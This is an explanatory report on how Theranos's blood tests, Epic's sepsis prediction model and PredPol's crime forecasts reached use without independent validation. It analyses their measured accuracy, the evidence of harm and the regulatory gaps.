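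Kidd and colleagues treated each laboratory as a black box, so they could not tell whether the finger-prick, the handling or the machine caused the differences. Blood counts and cholesterol are not immunoassays, so the study was probably measuring Theranos's modified commercial analysers and hardly testing the Edison. The volunteers were healthy, so the study does not show how Theranos performed on sick people, for whom an error matters most. Still, this kind of external validation needed no access to Theranos's laboratory and no cooperation from Holmes. Walgreens could have done it at any time after the launch by sending 60 employees to its own stores.

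### What inspectors found and what happened to patients

In October 2015 The Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines and suggested that it had cheated on proficiency testing. Federal inspectors then examined its California laboratory, and in January 2016 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which enforces CLIA, sent Theranos a list of deficiencies there. According to BioSpace, results were outside laboratories' allowed limits for a test of how long blood takes to clot, which doctors use to set doses of blood thinners. The wrong dose can cause bleeding or let a clot form.

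Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, testified at Holmes's trial that she checked an Edison before a patient's vitamin D test by running a sample whose true level she knew. The machine failed twice, each time giving an answer more than two standard deviations from that level. *Startup Ethics*, an analysis of the conduct of Theranos's scientists and engineers, recounts that a colleague from research and development then deleted two data points as outliers, ran the patient's sample and sent out a result. Cheung said this happened frequently. If errors follow a bell curve, a sound machine fails such a check about one time in 22, and twice in a row less than once in 400.

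In May 2016 news broke that Theranos had voided two years of Edison results. Fortune (2016), citing Walgreens' complaint against Theranos, reported that about 31,000 of the voided results had gone to Walgreens customers. A laboratory no longer stands behind a result it has voided, so some of the 31,000 may have been correct, but nobody can tell which. Walgreens ended the partnership on 12 June. In July the regulator revoked the California laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, from owning or running a blood-testing business for at least two years.

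No one has counted the patients who were harmed. One of them, Brittany Gould, testified that a Theranos result had led her nurse to tell her she was miscarrying, although the pregnancy was healthy. Some doctors noticed the problem early and stopped sending patients. Gary Betz, an internist in Phoenix, told The Wall Street Journal that he wanted more information and a better protocol before sending more. Some patients may have had no doctor to question their results, because Arizona had passed a law that let people buy the tests without a doctor's order.

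Under a consent decree with Arizona's attorney general, Theranos refunded everyone in the state who had bought a test. Customers also sued Walgreens, and in May 2023 a federal judge ruled that a jury could find it had been "willfully blind" to the fraud. Walgreens settled 11 days later, before any jury decided the question. Courthouse News' *Walgreens will pay more than $30 million in settlement over Theranos fraud* reports that the settlement covered roughly 198,000 customers, each due about $113, or double what they had spent on tests. Nearly 8,000 who had given finger-prick samples meant for the Edison could get up to $1,000. The customers had given up any claim for emotional distress, so these sums are a poor measure of the harm done.

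In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges that concerned patients. A separate jury convicted Balwani on both kinds of charges. Holmes was sentenced to just over 11 years and Balwani to almost 13. In January 2026, with almost six years left to serve, Holmes asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). Faheid (2026) reported in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* that she was approved in September 2026 to move to a halfway house in August 2027.

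### The gap in federal review

The FDA reviews most diagnostic devices before a manufacturer can sell them. It has long chosen not to enforce those requirements for laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory creates and uses itself. The usual justification is that CLIA already covers the laboratory. But CLIA inspectors, who visit about every two years, mainly check a laboratory's staff, records and procedures. They do not approve its devices, and Hunter testified that they do nothing to establish whether a test is viable.

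This difference shaped the Walgreens deal. The 2010 plan put Theranos devices inside the stores, where the FDA was likely to intervene. The 2012 plan moved them to a laboratory owned by Theranos, and the stores would only collect blood. Sobol and colleagues argue that Walgreens chose the new arrangement to avoid scrutiny. Walgreens points out that in 2011 it had postponed the launch until regulatory approval was in place, despite the risk of losing the deal to a competitor. The change let customers buy tests whose accuracy no federal agency had checked. In July 2015 the FDA cleared one Theranos test, for a herpes virus. Later an FDA inspector judged that the nanotainer was an uncleared medical device, and the company largely stopped taking finger-prick samples.

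The FDA tried to close the gap on 6 May 2024 with a rule stating that diagnostic products count as devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that it exceeded the agency's authority. The FDA did not appeal, and on 19 September 2025 it deleted the words from its regulations. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) welcomed the outcome on behalf of blood banks and related laboratories, which had argued that the rule would burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care.

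In *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the FDA estimated that dropping its rule on laboratory developed tests, which a court had struck down, would save about $1.4 billion a year and forgo benefits worth about $3.7 billion. Both estimates are very uncertain, with savings ranging from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion and lost benefits from $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion, so the rule might have cost more than it was worth. Because the court ruled on the agency's powers, a new rule would probably need an act of Congress. For now the FDA has gone back to its earlier policy, and a company can still sell a new blood test through its own certified laboratory without first showing the FDA that it works.

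## The Epic Sepsis Model in American hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. Early sepsis is hard to recognize. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals can be certain of a case afterwards but often not while it is developing.

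More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which released a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model runs inside Epic's record system and uses data already in the record to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The original version was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each item of data by a fixed weight and turns the total into a risk score. One item was whether the patient was on antibiotics. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

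Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It had built the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three unnamed health organizations. The performance figures appeared in documents for customers, so outsiders could not easily check them.

By 2021, 170 Epic customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It came with Epic's record system, so hospitals that already had that system did not need a new supplier. Hospitals also had reasons to want a sepsis alarm, since federal agencies judge them on how they handle sepsis and international treatment guidelines strongly recommend screening for it. Health systems commonly switch on such tools without testing them on their own patients, as Wong, Currey and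 colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### What the Michigan researchers measured

The University of Michigan's health system had a licence for the model. Singh chaired its committee on machine learning and became curious about how little vendors disclosed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. He and his colleagues reviewed the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Using criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, they found sepsis in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%. They then looked at the scores the model had produced before sepsis began.

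The Epic Sepsis Model had an AUC of 0.63. At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, it produced an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552 sepsis cases), and its positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971 flagged patients). Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they re-examined a patient every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find each case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

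The absence of an alert was not very informative either. About 5.4% of patients without an alert had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients. A vendor could truthfully say that 95% of patients without an alert were free of sepsis, but so were 93% of all patients.

In most of the model's 843 correct alerts, doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time. The model therefore raised about 38 alerts, including false ones, for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

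### Billing codes and late predictions

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the two sides had measured different things. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and these codes are an unreliable record of who was ill because hospitals and departments bill differently. Later evidence supports this explanation. Dutta and colleagues report that Cull and colleagues, who also identified sepsis by diagnostic codes, got an AUC of 0.83 for the original model.

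Epic also defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh said the company had therefore built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. Such a model cannot learn much about the cases clinicians miss, which are the ones a hospital wants an alarm for.

Timing can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. At 12:20 the model processes the order and sharply raises the patient's score. At three o'clock the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A study that counts every prediction made before three o'clock will count this as a warning more than two and a half hours early, although the doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage, because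 the data used for the prediction already contains information about the answer.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's performance came from such late predictions. They took 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, with sepsis in 4.9%, and scored the same model three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that a clinician had recognized a possible case. (Lactate builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen.)

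| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest count, the model did no better than guessing. Its alerts were right 5% of the time, and about 5% of all patients had sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so the strictest count covers most of the patients the model was supposed to help.

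Part of the fall occurs because the record holds less data early in a stay, which makes any model less accurate. To separate this effect from the influence of doctors' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the Epic model's fell further. A lactate test is also weak evidence that a doctor has recognized sepsis. When the researchers used only orders for antibiotics and fluids as the cut-off, the Epic model's AUC was 0.55. That is still too low to be useful, and the simple model had nearly matched Epic's on the more generous count.

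These findings came from one academic hospital, where patients tend to be very ill. A later study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022 examined why results varied between sites. The model did worse at hospitals that had more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other conditions. If so, the model works best at hospitals where sepsis is rarer, but the low base rate there makes a larger share of its alerts false.

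### Epic's reply

Epic first objected to the threshold. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that Michigan had picked a low value, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. But Michigan used that threshold, 6, for its live alerts, and it was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but caught fewer cases, and the model was already catching only a third. TechTarget reported that researchers who compared the model with simpler scoring rules in 2023 found that higher thresholds left too many cases undetected and delayed the alerts further. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the model's AUC of 0.63, because the AUC does not depend on a threshold.

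The company also said that the researchers had not tuned the model to their own patients, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The original version had fixed weights, so a hospital could tune little except the threshold. Rescaling the scores to match the local rate of sepsis would have kept the patients in the same order, so the AUC would not have changed.

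Epic's best point was that, in real time, the model would probably have identified the 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. Earlier antibiotics would be a real benefit to them, and a hospital might reasonably accept 38 alerts for each such patient. But the study does not show whether they would have been treated earlier, because a busy nurse may dismiss the useful alert along with the other 37.

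Epic responded to the charge of secrecy by saying that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could find accuracy figures on its UserWeb site. Epic had reported those figures itself, and reading the formula does not tell a hospital how often it will be wrong on that hospital's patients. Epic also complained that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies of the model. The best answer to the complaint about the definition is that Epic itself later adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) that the company began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it with that definition in 2022.

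### The second version

The new model adds together many small decision trees instead of one fixed formula, and hospitals can train it on their own past records. Sepsis-3, the consensus definition, requires a suspected infection along with failing organs. In a video call in February 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that the AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites.

This time outside researchers broadly confirmed the claim. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio, as the new version went live. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham in silent mode, where the system recorded the scores but did not show them to staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did the same at three Tufts hospitals around Boston,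 with a version not trained on local records.

| Site | Encounters | Sepsis | AUC | Correct alerts when catching about 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems | 227,091 | 3.3% | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts | 31,951 | 3.3% | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Wong and colleagues also ran the old version in the background on the same patients, so theirs is the fairest comparison. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's was higher at every site. Late predictions seem to matter much less for the new version. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC stayed high for scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate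 test.

A hospital should still not expect an AUC of 0.89 on its wards. More than two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. These patients are easy to rank below septic ones, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients, so comparing its 0.63 with the new 0.89 exaggerates the improvement.

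The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts. The Michigan analysis excluded 30% of sepsis patients because they met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores calculated before then.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual way of calculating the AUC also overstates the model's accuracy. Most studies judge each patient by a single highest score. At Tufts, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours and those with it 6.8 days, so most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm. Clinicians, however, get an alert at a particular hour and have to decide whether to act on it. For each hour of a stay, the researchers therefore took the highest score of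 the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were right, which is 24 false alerts for each true one.

In other hour-by-hour tests, Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 over an eight-hour horizon with the locally trained version, and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours, so the Tufts figure is probably at the low end. Even so, staff at Wong's four sites would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next twelve hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a while after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, correct alerts. A hospital that silences repeat alerts would need to test the model with the silencing switched on.

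Researchers at Northwell Health pooled outside tests of Epic's tools published up to August 2025 and got an AUC of 0.65 for sepsis. An Epic spokesperson replied that most of those studies concerned first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is true, but many hospitals were still using the first-generation sepsis model. In August 2025 Epic counted more than 100 organizations still using it, and 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, using the new version for live predictions.

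### What is known about harm

The validations measured how well the model predicted sepsis. None showed that it caused a patient to die or deteriorate. Doctors may have recognized the illness unaided in many of the 1,709 patients in the Michigan study who had no alert. The model could have harmed patients it missed only if staff were less vigilant because no alert came, and nobody has measured how often that happened.

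Kamran and colleagues suggest that false alarms could also lead to unnecessary antibiotics or draw staff away from sicker patients, but they did not measure either effect. There is better evidence that the alerts wore staff out. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused them in April 2020, within weeks of its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained that there were too many. STAT reports that elsewhere doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off.

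Evidence of benefit is also weak. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time it took sepsis patients to get antibiotics with the original model. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after their hospital introduced an alert based on that model. Dutta and colleagues distrust that result. Cull's team compared patients before and after the change and identified them through billing codes. Hospitals tend to diagnose milder cases during a sepsis campaign, and those patients are more likely to survive regardless of treatment.

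*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a larger before-and-after study from 2026, covers 101,138 encounters at one health system. It estimates what would have happened without the model by projecting forward from the earlier period. Inpatient mortality was 1.21% once staff could see the scores, against an expected 1.82%, and antibiotic use was also lower. The result is encouraging but hard to credit to the alert alone. Mortality from all causes was a third lower than expected, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths, so the alert would have had to prevent almost all sepsis-related deaths. The share of patients with sepsis also fell, which suggests that the hospital was treating a different mix of patients in the four months after staff could see the scores than in the 14 months before. A trial that randomly assigned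 wards or patients to the alert would avoid this problem.

### Why no regulator asked for a test

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from FDA review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must display or analyse medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software.

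The exemption relies on clinicians to catch a program's errors. This suits reminders about drug interactions, which a doctor can look up, better than it suits a sepsis score. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient, but cannot tell from the score how often such alerts are right at that hospital. The Michigan team needed tens of thousands of records to find that out.

Epic's model reached hospitals without FDA review. It had been in use for four years when the agency issued guidance in 2022 that read the exemption more narrowly and counted software meant for time-critical decisions as a device. On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance and dropped the reference to time-critical decisions, although it had defended its earlier positions a year before, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things*. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026)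 notes that the agency made the change without asking for public comment.

It is unclear whether sepsis alerts can now avoid FDA review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as less than a fundamental deregulation, and the training organization CITI Program says the FDA still treats time-critical alarms, such as sepsis alerts, as devices. The FDA has authorized at least one competing sepsis tool, so companies can get a review if they want one.

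Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required companies that sell certified record systems to tell users how they tested each predictive tool they supply and how it performed, among other facts. The rule does not require testing on outside data, and a company can state that no external validation is available. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements.

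## PredPol and the accuracy of crime forecasts

PredPol sold police forces a daily forecast of where crime would happen, shown as squares on a map. Each square was about 500 feet on a side and covered one type of crime and one patrol shift. Officers were meant to visit the squares when they had no calls to answer, and the company told forces that seeing officers there would deter offenders. Its website quoted a police sergeant in Plainfield, New Jersey, saying that a restaurant robbery had happened 10 feet from a prediction. Los Angeles police began using the software in 2011, and dozens of other American forces adopted it. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

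### From crime reports to boxes

The method comes from the study of earthquakes. A large earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and the extra risk then fades. Some crimes follow a similar pattern, since a burglar who has found one easy house may come back to the street. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the expected rate of crime in box n at time t:

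λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from a year of crime reports. The sum covers earlier crimes in the box, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary today raises the expected rate by 0.02 burglaries a day. This increase halves about every week and adds up to 0.2 expected burglaries in the long run.

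Nobody knows which crimes are aftershocks, so the software starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω. It uses them to calculate the probability that each crime was triggered by an earlier one, uses those probabilities to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. In Los Angeles, the police records system sent the software new reports every hour. At four each morning, the software scored every box and mapped the top 20 for each shift. It used only the type, place and time of crimes, with no data about individual people.

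PredPol's boxes moved less than the earthquake comparison suggests. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97% of one day's boxes were flagged again the next day, and 62% were still flagged a month later. The software mostly flagged places with a long record of crime.

### The company's own trial

Mohler and colleagues ran their trials with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, between 2011 and 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose boxes 150 metres on a side, normally 20 for each 12-hour shift. In Kent nobody passed the boxes to patrols. In Los Angeles a random draw decided each day whether a division would patrol the algorithm's boxes or the analyst's, and officers did not know which they had because the maps looked alike. Patrols could change the number of crimes in the boxes they visited, so in the Southwest division the researchers scored each method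 on the days when officers had the other method's boxes.

| Share of crimes that fell in a box | Algorithm | Analyst | Map of the past week's crimes | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts, and this result is hard to dismiss because the trial used random assignment and maps that hid which method had produced them. But the trial didn't compare the algorithm with a simple count of each box's crimes over the past year. Since the algorithm's boxes hardly moved, such a count might have predicted nearly as many crimes. The researchers do cite earlier work in which a model of this kind outperformed long-run homicide maps.

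The paper is better known for another figure, a 7.4% reduction in crime. The researchers estimated this by comparing each day's crime in a division with the minutes officers had spent in the boxes. Every thousand minutes in the algorithm's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, out of about 58. The researchers projected savings of $17 million a year across Los Angeles. Time spent in the analysts' boxes was associated with about half the reduction, too little to distinguish from no effect.

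This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on prediction. The maps were assigned at random, but the time officers spent patrolling the boxes was not. Officers went to the boxes when they had spare time, which they have more of on days with little crime, so patrol time and low crime would be correlated even if patrols deterred nobody. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% range of about half a crime to eight crimes a week. If the algorithm and the analysts had equal effects, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one more than 40% of the time.

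Because days were assigned at random, a simpler check is to compare all the crime on algorithm days with all the crime on analyst days. The paper's totals are 5.6 crimes a day on both kinds of day in Foothill, 8.7 against 8.9 in North Hollywood, and 8.4 on both in Southwest. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of a few per cent, but these totals show hardly any. The claimed reduction of 4.3 crimes a week also doesn't fit well with what happened inside the boxes. In Southwest, 46 crimes fell in the algorithm's boxes over 117 days without directed patrols there, and 38 over 117 days with them, a drop of about one crime every two weeks. Preventing all 46 would have saved fewer than three a week, so most of the claimed reduction must have come from outside the boxes. That could happen if offenders who see a patrol car avoid committing crimes for the rest of the day, as the researchers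 suggest, but they did not measure this.

The 7.4% figure compares patrols in the algorithm's boxes with no patrols there, but CrimeSolutions, a United States Justice Department website that reviews crime programmes, describes it as an improvement over patrols based on analysts' predictions. A police chief who read only that page would think the software had been proven better than the department's own analysts.

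Two of the paper's seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, had founded PredPol, and they and three others held its stock. The remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police, which were trying out the product. The paper discloses these ties, and nothing in it suggests misconduct, but because all seven authors had them, the trial could not count as verification of the company's claim.

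### What outside evaluators could establish

*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, was the closest thing to an outside evaluation of PredPol in the city that was its largest showcase. By then the city used PredPol only for car theft and thefts from vehicles. Inspectors wanted to compare patrol time in the boxes PredPol flagged with changes in crime, but the department's two systems for recording patrol time gave very different totals. For 2018, one system recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and the other recorded 901. In Harbor, the figures were 9 hours and 373. The inspectors abandoned the detailed comparison and drew no conclusion about whether the software reduced crime.

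In January 2019 the Los Angeles Police Department logged 24,247 visits to PredPol's boxes, and 74% lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. The two boxes with the most recorded time both contained police buildings. After eight years of using PredPol, the department could not say what benefit, if any, it had gained, and the inspector general recommended that it look for independent evaluations.

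RAND, a non-profit research institute, evaluated similar forecasts, though not PredPol's. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, had built their own statistical model to predict which blocks were likely to have a property crime in the next month. In 2012, three districts used its maps and three used ordinary maps of recent crime. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. Two of the three did have 35% less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months, but officers there were also working unusually hard, and the gain disappeared as their hours fell. With so few districts and such uneven effort, the trial could have missed a real benefit. It does show that the forecasts added little to what the police already had, because the predicted hot spots changed so slowly that the department needed to run the model only once a month.

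Chicago's system made forecasts about individual people. In March 2013 the police drew up a list of 426 residents at high risk of being killed, based on whom they had been arrested with. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed them for a year. Three were among the city's 405 homicide victims. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people left off it, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, an estimate based on only nine arrests. They may have been arrested more often because detectives treated the list as a set of suspects.

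People on the Chicago list were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, but the list was nearly useless for predicting who would be killed, because 99.3% of the people on it were not. Saunders and colleagues warn that when a baseline is very low, a large percentage improvement in prediction may make no practical difference. PredPol's record in Plainfield raises the same problem.

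### 23,631 predictions in Plainfield

The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, based *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) on data that PredPol had left on an unprotected server. Crime forecasts are hard to check after the fact. If the software predicts a burglary, an officer parks in the predicted box and no burglary follows, either the forecast was wrong or the officer prevented the crime. Only boxes that no officer visited avoid this ambiguity, and finding them requires records of where officers went.

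The reporters asked 38 police departments for those records. Most said they did not have them or that they were not public, and one sent only a day or two of data. Only Plainfield sent enough, and its records showed so few visits that the reporters at first thought the file was incomplete. The police explained that they had paid for the software but hardly ever used it to direct patrols, and that any visits were coincidence. Captain David Guarino said he was unfamiliar with the sergeant's story about the restaurant robbery. Because the department rarely acted on the predictions, it had unintentionally run a silent test of the software, like those hospitals later ran on Epic's sepsis alarm.

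Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, PredPol's software issued 23,760 predictions for the city, 80 a day. Officers had entered 129 of the predicted boxes, so The Markup excluded those and checked the other 23,631 against crime reports. A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the right type happened in the box at any time in a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. The reporters also enlarged the boxes to 600 feet on a side to allow for imprecise addresses. Even so, fewer than 100 predictions were correct, under 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery or aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. Including the boxes that officers had entered did not change the result much. The Markup published its code and data.

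Victims report fewer than half of crimes to the police, so some of the forecasts counted as wrong may have been right. The test also covered only one small city, Plainfield, in one year. The company did not respond to the findings.

These rates look far worse than the 4.7% to 9.8% in the company's trial because they measure something different. Mohler and colleagues reported the share of crimes that fell in a box (sensitivity), while The Markup's headline figure is the share of boxes that had a crime (positive predictive value). By the first measure, 20 of 139 robberies and assaults (14%) and 8 of 116 burglaries (7%) fell in Plainfield's boxes. By the second, the algorithm did little better in Los Angeles than in Plainfield, with 46 correct predictions from 4,680 boxes in Southwest, or about 1%. A careful buyer could have calculated from the company's own paper in 2015 that 99% of the boxes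 would be wrong.

### What random boxes would have scored

A forecast that is right 0.6% of the time can still be much better than guessing. Plainfield had 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days. A shift lasts 0.47 of a day, so the average shift had 139 ÷ 297 × 0.47, or 0.22 of them. The city covers about six square miles, enough for about 465 squares 600 feet on a side. A box placed at random would therefore be right 0.22 ÷ 465 of the time, or about 0.05%.

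| | Robbery or aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Correct boxes | 32 | 8 |
| Correct boxes expected at random | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Boxes needed for one correct one | 179 | 1,268 |

(The 32 correct boxes cover only 20 crimes because shifts overlapped. The burglary column assumes one correct box for each burglary caught.)

The robbery and assault forecasts were about 12 times as good as random, which luck could not plausibly explain. The burglary forecasts were twice as good as random, but randomly placed boxes would get eight or more right about one time in 20, so the forecasts may have been no better than chance. The Markup's summary, that the software was slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", is fair for the burglary forecasts but too harsh for the robbery ones.

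Whether a score of 12 times random would help a patrol depends on how much crime an officer can prevent with it. If a visit lasts 20 minutes, the average in both Los Angeles and Plainfield, and deters crime while the officer is there and for two hours afterwards, roughly as long as Mohler and colleagues think the effect may last, it protects a box for about a fifth of the shift. With one robbery or assault for every 179 boxes, officers would have to make about 860 visits, or nearly 290 hours of patrol, to prevent one crime, even if every visit worked perfectly. They would need about 10,000 visits if they chose boxes at random, but no police force patrols that way.

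A better baseline is what officers already know. Crime clusters heavily, and The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the blocks. Boxes placed at random on those blocks would have captured 11 times as many incidents as boxes placed at random across the city. The comparison is loose, because the Seattle study covers all types of crime and identifies the worst blocks in hindsight. But it suggests that any experienced sergeant's list of Plainfield's worst blocks could have done about as well as the robbery forecasts.

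Officers elsewhere had reached this conclusion without any calculations. Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which has about twice as many people as Plainfield, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When the department complained, the company replied that the software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime". This is the same base rate problem, and the warning would have been useful before the sale.

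### How well the harms are shown

Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of PredPol and $15,500 for a second. Guarino thought the city could have spent the money on a summer mentoring programme that once had about 80 children. By 2019 Los Angeles was getting the software free, but its officers still spent time on it.

Critics mainly objected that the software sent police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) covers 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties. Almost everywhere, the whiter or richer a neighbourhood was, the fewer predictions it got. Many white neighbourhoods had none, while nearby communities of colour had thousands. The company already knew this could happen, because its founders had published a paper in 2018 that found the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino residents of Indianapolis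 up to 400% more than white ones. The paper also described a fairer version that was less accurate. Brian MacDonald, the chief executive, said the company had not adopted the change because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. His argument assumes that policing the predicted areas protected people, and the evidence for that was thin.

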